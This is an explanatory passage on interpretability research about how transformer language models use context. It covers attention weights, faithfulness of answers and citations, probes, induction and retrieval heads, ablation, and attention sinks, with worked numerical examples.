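# What attention patterns and probes show about how transformers use context

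## Attention, context use and two meanings of faithfulness

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses attention to move information from one part of a text to another. Each time the model produces a word, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly it reads from each earlier part of the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned as a side benefit that people could inspect the weights and perhaps learn how the model worked.

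That hope has since become more practical. Many applications give the model a text, called the context, along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages and places them in the prompt; in summarisation, the prompt contains a whole document. Readers would like to know whether the answer came from the context, and the attention weights, which anyone running the model can easily extract, look like a record of that.

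Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two things that tend to get mixed up: whether an answer agrees with the context, and whether an account of how the model reached that answer, such as a highlighted sentence or a citation, matches what the model computed. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### One step of generation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The original transformer had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that GPT-3 and many later models keep only the decoder.

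The step begins with a lookup: each token has a learned vector, 512 numbers long in the original model and far longer in large ones. The original model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the first hidden state of that position, and a stack of layers then updates it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at position *i* in layer *l* as

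$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *f* the output of its feed-forward block (the formula leaves out some rescaling of the vectors). The first term on the right is the residual connection. Because each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it, whatever an early layer wrote stays there unless a later one cancels it. The feed-forward block consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, and it treats every position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another. So if a passage in the context has any effect on the next token, that effect has to travel through attention heads somewhere in the stack.

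A layer contains several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original model. Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q_i$, which stands for what position *i* is looking for, a key $k_i$, which stands for what it offers to others, and a value vector $v_i$, the content that other positions can copy. The attention weight with which position *i* reads from position *j* is

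$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to be large when $d_k$ is large, so Vaswani and colleagues divide them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep them in a range where training works well. The softmax turns the scores into weights. The limit $m \le i$ expresses the causal mask. The implementation sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so each position reads only from itself and earlier positions.

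The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and multiplies it by an output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two formulas have separable roles. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, which is all an attention weight describes. Values and the output matrix determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy to the hidden state.

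In this example, a model predicts the token after the three-token prompt "Lima lies in". One head has $d_k = 4$, and its query at "in" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the bottom row of the table. The row for "lies" assumes scaled scores of 0 and 1.

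| Position that reads | Weight on "Lima" | Weight on "lies" | Weight on "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lima" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "lies" | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| "in" | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The value vectors in this example, shortened to two numbers each, are (1, 0) for "Lima", (0, 4) for "lies" and (1, 0) for "in". The weighted sum at "in" is about (0.76, 0.98). "Lies" has only slightly more than a third of the weight of "Lima" but contributes more because its value vector is four times as long. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state at "in" into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

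Every row of the table sums to one, so a head can't give every position zero weight, however low the scores are. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 2, 1 and 0 yield the same weights as −98, −99 and −100. If nothing in the text is relevant to what a head does, its weight still has to go somewhere. In trained models it often goes to an attention sink, a position (frequently the first token) that draws much attention regardless of its meaning. A weight of 0.665 is therefore only a share of a fixed total and doesn't measure how much relevant text the head had to read.

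A token also has no single attention weight. The decoder of the original transformer had six layers of eight self-attention heads, so each pair of positions had 48 weights, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. In the upper layers, the positions also no longer stand for single words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a weight reflects one point in the computation, and that the representation it applies to may already contain information from other inputs. A late head that attends to "lies" could be using information that an earlier head copied there from "Lima".

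### What it means to use the context

Since the weights do not settle the matter by themselves, one needs a definition of use that does not mention them. The usual one is an intervention: remove or change a part of the context and see whether the output changes. If the model's answer depended on that part, the answer should become less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure this with the drop in log-probability. For a response *R*, a query *Q*, a context *C* and a part *s* of the context, it is

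$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s,\, Q)$$

If deleting one sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.1, the log-probability drops by log 8, or about 2.1. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with a 98-sentence context, two sentences were responsible for most of the response. More generally, only a few sentences in a context changed the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more.

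The same idea can be applied to the whole context at once. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long documents, tests twelve models with and without the document that contains the answer. Average accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.31 without it, so most of the performance came from the documents. Some of the answers the models still got right were public knowledge, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals. These facts came from parametric memory, the knowledge stored in a model's weights during training.

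Removal is the best test available, but it is imperfect. Bastings and Filippova raise the known problem that a text with a part removed may look unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may drop for that reason alone. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so someone who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither.

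How much a model uses its context also varies with the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements about the capitals of countries that contradicted what the models had memorised, and recorded whether the answers followed the statement or the memorised fact. Changing only the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points. A result on context use therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and it would be rash to treat it as a trait of the model.

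### Agreement with the context

Context faithfulness, by contrast, is the agreement of an answer with the supplied text. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, defines a reasoning step as faithful to the context if every claim it introduces is directly supported by the references or follows logically from them. A contextual hallucination is generated content that the context does not support. Context faithfulness does not depend on truth. As *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) notes, a model can faithfully follow a context that is wrong, and it can give a correct answer that has no basis in the context.

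*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an answer that agrees with the context but may not use it. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, the retrieved passage says that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. Practically every language model has that fact in its parametric memory and would have given the same answer without the passage, so we can't tell from the output whether the model used it.

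A purely behavioural definition cannot distinguish the two. *Lost-in-the-Later* classifies whatever the context entails as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric knowledge, so "Berlin" counts as contextual however the model arrived at it. This is reasonable for measuring agreement, but it doesn't measure whether the model used the context. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to measuring use with pairs of contexts for the same question, one that contains the information needed and one that lacks it. The model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. If it answers correctly in the second, that suggests that it relied on memory.

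The reverse mismatch also occurs when a model misinterprets a sentence in its context and generates a false statement. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, so the model used the context, but the context does not support the answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The second meaning of faithfulness concerns explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider plausible but unfaithful explanations the most dangerous, for instance when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

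They illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct outputs, even though the highlights are unrelated to which words mattered to the model. They therefore rule out human judgement in tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Similarly, if the highest attention weights fall on the sentence that a human reader would have underlined, the attention map is plausible but may not be faithful.

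One can test a map of important words by erasure. If the map is right, deleting the highest-ranked words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. In 2019 a dispute began over whether attention weights pass such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the tests usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They also argue that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful on every input, and they would rather judge faithfulness by degree for particular models, tasks and inputs. Faithfulness remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

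### Sources that influence and sources that support

A citation in a generated answer is a small explanation, so both meanings of faithfulness apply to it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. Corroboration is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. Contribution depends on what caused the particular model's output. That paper focuses on training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to the context. In the case of the misread sentence, a search for support finds nothing, while a search for influence finds the sentence the model misread, which a person checking the answer would want to see.

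Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite retrieved passages. They took a short phrase from an answer, appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The model then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited. They suspect that the model often answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words, which they call post-rationalization.

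These raw rates can mislead because the model sometimes cites the same document with no phrase added. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted that baseline rate. For documents that the first answer had already cited for another sentence, the subtraction removed the entire apparent effect. For relevant but uncited documents, an effect remained in 9% to 15% of claims on three datasets built from Wikipedia and in 3% on one built from web pages. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the experimenters copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary.

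The experiment shows that citations can follow surface wording, but not where the answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and attached the wrong label the second time. Testing this would require removing the article or looking inside the model.

### Probes

One way of looking inside is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal quantities. The researcher collects examples with known labels, runs the language model on each and records a vector *x*, which could be a hidden state or the attention weights of all heads on a passage. A common choice of probe is logistic regression,

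$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where training adjusts the numbers in *w* and *b* until *p* is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The language model itself does not change. What the score means depends entirely on the labels. If a positive example is one where deleting the passage changed the answer, the probe predicts context use. If it is one where an annotator found a claim without support, the probe predicts a failure of context faithfulness, even though its input is the same set of weights.

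A probe with many inputs can memorise its training examples, so it has to be tested on examples it has not seen. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which deals with detecting reliance on memory, uses a typical procedure called five-fold cross-validation. It splits the 250 examples for each model into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. As a control, it also shuffles the labels, which should bring a sound detector down to chance. Even a good result shows only a correlation, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

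The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two unsupported answers, the positive examples here, receive scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two supported answers receive 0.7 and 0.2. The unsupported answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

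AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how well one will work in practice. If one answer in twenty is unsupported, a detector that catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones will be correct in only about 17% of its alarms.

A person can read attention weights directly or use them as input to a probe, and the choice affects how reliable the conclusions are. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that simple averages over all heads are an unreliable guide to which tokens influenced an output, whereas a method that learns how much to rely on each head comes close to the results of removing text. This section covers what one can infer from attention weights, alone or through a probe, about whether a model used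 its context, whether its answer agrees with that context, and whether an explanation built from the weights accurately describes the model's computation.

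## Attention heads that retrieve information from context

Attention weights are most informative about context use when researchers know both where a head attends and what it does with the text there. The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Retrieval heads, which copy facts out of long documents, are less well understood, but their behavior is closer to what people want a model to do with a retrieved passage.

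### Induction heads

Suppose a prompt contains the odd phrase "kettle violet", goes on for a few hundred words and then reaches "kettle" again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict "violet". Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism in two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for it in larger ones. It needs two heads in different layers:

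1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "violet" to the token just before it and adds information about "kettle" to the hidden state at "violet".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the updated hidden states. Its key at "violet" now mostly reflects "kettle", the token that came before.
3. At the second "kettle", the induction head's query matches that key, so most of its attention weight goes to "violet".
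4. The value vector and the output matrix copy "violet" to the second "kettle", which raises the score of "violet" as the next token.

An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour when the model is shown a random sequence twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so a correct prediction in the repeat has to come from the context.

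Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and in the same window the models became much better at using earlier text. They measured this by how much lower the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Some predictions got worse, however. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and after the change the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" a third time.

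Two abrupt changes at the same time could have a common cause, so they also altered the architecture. One-layer models don't normally develop induction heads, because the previous-token head has to act in an earlier layer. In the altered models, each key is a mixture of the usual key and the one before it,

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where training sets the number $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary. The one-layer models then improved as the deeper ones had, and the deeper ones improved earlier. The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

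Later work narrowed the claim. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the fall in loss, but many people use the term for few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. They identified function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in the examples, replacing one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measuring how much this restored the right answer.

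Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most. Ablating induction heads also seemed to reduce it, but the two groups overlap in behaviour. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were left intact, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers and selected induction heads by attention pattern alone, though they tested both on other tasks. On the loss measure used by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads still mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. This supports Olsson and colleagues' finding about loss, but the finding doesn't extend to few-shot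 learning in large models.

Models can also reuse a text without copying it verbatim. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words and contribute to tasks such as translation. When they ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The models were still using the context, but a test for literal copying alone would have missed this.

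### Retrieval heads

An induction head continues repeated text, but answering a question about a document usually requires the model to retrieve information that isn't in the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of retrieval in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, using needle-in-a-haystack tests. They inserted a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as San Francisco's best activity.

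For every token of the answer, they look up which position receives the highest attention weight from a given head. The head scores a hit if that position lies inside the needle and holds the same token as the one the model is generating. With *N* as the set of needle tokens and $G_h$ as the set that head *h* hits, the retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|G_h \cap N|}{|N|}$$

so a head that hits nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average this over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads did so in the models they examined, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model kept largely the same retrieval heads as the original, but their positions did not carry over between model families.

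The score uses the attention weights and the generated token but ignores the value vectors, so a head could score highly and contribute nothing to the answer. Induction heads will often score highly too, because once the model has started copying the needle, they attend to the needle's next token. The score therefore only identifies candidates, which Wu and colleagues tested by masking them.

Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, dropped every model's needle-in-a-haystack score below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. The masked models still wrote fluent sentences, but one recommended going to the beach, when the needle mentioned a sandwich and a park. With fewer heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park.

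The effects of masking retrieval heads differ across tasks, which also suggests that these heads are specifically involved in using context. On questions about recent news articles, which Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have answered from parametric memory, masking them lowered F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. When the same model answered exam-style questions without writing out its reasoning, masking made little difference, presumably because the model was drawing on memory.

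The unmasked models also failed sometimes. In some failures, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, an attention sink, and the model made something up. In others, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack. Active retrieval heads therefore suggest that the model is reading from the context, but it may be reading the wrong passage.

Research in 2026 confirmed that such heads matter but revised the idea that they form a small, fixed set. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the criterion separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads qualified for an average token, but 238 qualified at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active for either of two consecutive tokens were active for both. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that their weaker retrieval heads responded only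 to certain tokens, and the new counts suggest that such heads do much of the retrieval.

Lin and colleagues also ran the model once at each step, identified the heads that qualified as retrieval heads, discarded the token, masked those heads and generated the token again. Retrieval collapsed at nearly all document lengths and needle positions. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the overall ranking hurt retrieval much less. Part of this gap comes from the design, because they chose the masked heads after seeing which token the model was about to produce, and many of the top-ranked heads would have been inactive at that step. The result still shows that a list of retrieval heads compiled from averages misses much of what happens at a particular token.

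The share of retrieval heads, about 5%, can vary with how a model divides its attention layers. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those with fewer, wider heads have a comparable number of retrieval heads, and so a larger share. The criterion for selecting heads also varies. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving long-context answers, selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant context in realistic tasks, without requiring a literal copy.

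### How much attention goes to copying

These tests use text in which copying is the right thing to do. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) instead measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. Of the rest, roughly half stayed within the nearest 64 tokens, and 18.4% went to content words further back. The classic induction target, the token after the last occurrence of the current one, received 1.7% of the non-sink attention, or about 0.7% of all attention. Another 1.7% of the non-sink attention went to targets found in the same way but by matching a mid-layer hidden state instead of the token.

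Induction can matter even if its average share of attention is small, because the census averages over every head and every position, and at most positions in a novel there is nothing useful to copy. If ten heads out of 1,024 put all their weight on the right word and the others put none on it, that word would receive less than 1% of the total attention and might still determine the prediction. Attention to tokens that follow an earlier match is very unevenly distributed across heads. One head in layer 18 gives them about half of its non-sink attention.

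Oskin also tested how well the heads' attention predicts the model's output. He picked 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word, and predicted that the model would repeat whatever followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a simple predictor based on word statistics raised agreement with the model's top choice by about 1.6 percentage points. Always using the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points. The heads that attend mostly to the previous token added next to nothing, although attention to the previous token makes up 8.1% of non-sink attention. Yet an induction head depends on such a head to prepare its keys. The amount of attention and its direct value for prediction are therefore poor guides to how important a head is to the model. The census can't show which heads are important, since Oskin ablated none in it.

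Longer matches attract more attention. A token following a one-token match received 1.7 times the attention that heads usually give at that distance, and one following a two-token match received 3.8 times. But literal matching doesn't explain every choice. In about a tenth of the rule's applications, the 16 heads led to the right word when a search for the longest repeated phrase did not. In about four-fifths of those cases, the occurrence they picked shared no preceding token with the current text. In one example, the word after "said the" was "sergeant", which the heads picked from a scene hundreds of tokens earlier.

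### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, break the dot product of query and key into interpretable parts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a first name. Leaving out bias and error terms, and the scaling of the scores, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features,

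$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\, (W_Q u_f) \cdot (W_K u_g)$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of feature *f* at the reading position, $b_g$ is the strength of feature *g* at the position it reads from, $u_f$ and $u_g$ are their directions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. A large term in the sum identifies two features that together drew the head's attention.

In one example, a prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Early heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", as the induction account predicts. But at the second "Aunt", the later heads' attention scores come from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, so these heads do more than match a repeated token. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle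 feature at "Sally", only where it entered the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the experiment tests specifically why the heads attended to "Sally".

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to heads across ordinary text. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". Its queries and keys match on the vowel sound, and it then copies the line break as a plain induction head would. Another head, which earlier work had found to track the width of lines, also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words, so the earlier label was correct for the task studied but incomplete.

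Luger and colleagues' most instructive example for reading attention maps comes from a text about a trip to Zambia. One head writes features for Zambia, taken from the name of a Zambian charity, into the hidden state at an unrelated "a". At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", a later head puts a weight of 0.87 on that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An attention map would highlight the "a", even though the information stored there came from the charity's name. Bastings and Filippova warned about this kind of mixing.

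Feature pairs explain a single score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, ask instead why some heads show regular patterns from one token to the next and others jump around. Many current models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. For a query at position *t* and a key at position *i*, the score is then

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_m \|q_t^{(m)}\|\,\|k_i^{(m)}\| \cos\!\big(\phi_{t,i}^{(m)} + (i-t)\,\theta_m\big)$$

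where *m* runs over the pairs, $\phi$ is the angle between query and key before rotation, and $\theta_m$ is the speed at which pair *m* rotates. If successive queries are nearly the same and a slowly rotating pair dominates the sum, the scores barely change as the text grows, and the head keeps returning to the same positions. This is how an attention sink looks. If successive keys are similar as well, the high weights move forward one position at a time and form a diagonal.

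When queries change sharply between tokens, the attention weights also change abruptly, and Yang and colleagues give retrieval heads as the typical case. That fits the turnover Lin and colleagues observed, since a head that fetches facts has to retrieve whichever one comes next in the answer. This account explains the shape of the attention pattern but not what the head contributes to the output.

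### Testing a head by removing it

An attention pattern identifies a candidate head, but establishing the head's function requires an intervention. Kadem and Zheng reach a similar view in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). The simplest intervention sets a head's output to zero. Because the rest of the model may never have received a zero from that head, researchers often substitute the head's average output, as Yin and Steinhardt did. The ablation in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes what the head copies but leaves its attention weights unchanged. Ablating an equal number of random heads for comparison shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen ones.

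Ablation results can be hard to interpret because the rest of the model may react to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer is ablated, another layer compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score after the head was ablated. If a head contributes 1.0 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.6. The paper found this self-repair for many heads in later layers, though it was incomplete.

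This compensation makes a head look less important than it was in the intact model, so a large drop in performance, well beyond what ablating random heads produces, is still good evidence that the model needed the head for that task. Small drops are harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that heads can be redundant, in which case removing only one of a pair reveals little about its role. Ablating groups as well as single heads addresses this problem, but a group can include heads that matter for another reason, as Yin and Steinhardt found when they separated induction heads from function-vector heads.

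Researchers can also prevent part of the compensation by freezing attention patterns. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that, without the freeze, later heads started attending to "Sally" when the edited heads stopped.

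Lin and colleagues directly measured how retrieval heads compensate for one another. As they masked more of the heads active at each step in Llama-3.1-8B, other heads began to meet the retrieval criterion, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the 20 highest-ranked heads overall. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20 heads. The replacement heads attended to the needle but clearly did not restore the model's ability to answer correctly. A score of zero may hide some partial retrieval, because only exact answers counted as correct.

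## Why a high attention weight can have little effect

A word with an attention weight of 0.80 may have little effect on the model's output. Most people who look at an attention map conclude from such a weight that the word mattered, without removing any heads to check. That conclusion can fail at several points between the softmax and the next token. Researchers have found corrections for most of these points, but each is partial.

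### Weights and value vectors

As the "Lima lies in" example showed, a long value vector can outweigh a large weight. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.80 on a position whose value vector has a norm (length) of 0.1 after multiplication by the output matrix, and a weight of 0.15 on a position whose vector has a norm of 2. The contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.30. On an attention map, the first position looks more than five times as important as the second, but it contributes about a quarter as much.

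Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed to measure the length of the whole product,

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j\|$$

They applied it to BERT, an older transformer that reads a text in both directions, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads put very large weights on it. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that changing these weights did not affect BERT's predictions, which is odd if a weight measures importance. The value vectors explain this result, because the separators' weights and the lengths of their transformed vectors had a rank correlation of −0.69. The largest weights therefore tended to fall on the shortest vectors, and the separators contributed little.

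For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so the weights did not consistently overstate or understate those words' effect. The vector lengths also varied less than in the example above. A typical vector's length was within about 22% of its head's average, although in the most variable head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. In BERT, at least, correcting for vector length matters most for special tokens and punctuation.

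Kobayashi and colleagues also used the norms to infer which German word a translation model used for each English word. In the best layer, the error rate against human word alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, it was above 60% with either, so the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between weights and norms. Agreement with human alignments is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to faithfulness, since the model could have used a different word from the one a human would pick.

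### Attention sinks

Decoder-only models put even more weight on tokens that contribute little. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, this gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave a perplexity of 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so it hardly mattered what the tokens were.

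They called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to one. If the sink has weight $\alpha_s$ and someone removes it, every other weight in the row grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha_s}$$

With $\alpha_s = 0.8$, deleting the sink makes a nearly idle head copy five times as much from all the other tokens. This complicates removal tests, because deleting a sink can badly damage the output even though its value vector contributed almost nothing. Replacing the token, as Xiao and colleagues did with the line breaks, separates the effect of losing its value vector from the effect of increasing the other tokens' weights.

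The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can read from it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, add that the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden states never depend on the rest of the text and can act as a constant. In Llama-3-8B, they found that its hidden state becomes far longer than those of other tokens after the first few layers, while its keys and values are much shorter than average. The first token still gets a large attention weight because queries throughout the text point in roughly the same direction as its key, which produces a high score even though the key is short.

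This alignment seems to arise differently in different models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention on the first token and the length of its hidden state both jump around layer 2. This suggests a link but doesn't establish one. GPT-2 adds a learned constant to every query, and in an intervention reported in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), setting that constant to zero drastically weakened the sink.

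Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training models of about 60 million parameters with altered attention. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave a token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Attention in each head | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value vector is zero | 0.0% |
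| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value vector is long | 25.9% |
| Sigmoid weights, not required to sum to one | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid weights, rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% |

All five versions had nearly the same loss. In the second version, the extra key became the sink in 73% of heads. In the third, the extra key had a long value vector, and the attention moved back to the first token. So the heads learned to put spare weight where it would add least to the output, and they needed a sink only when the weights had to sum to one. The result for unscaled sigmoid weights also held in a one-billion-parameter model, where the sink rate fell from 45% to 2.5%.

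### Why idle heads are useful

The softmax explains why an idle head needs a sink but not why so many heads are idle. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and if it did this at full strength in every layer, the hidden states would become so similar that the model could no longer tell the tokens apart. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token *i* can alter the final hidden state at position *j*:

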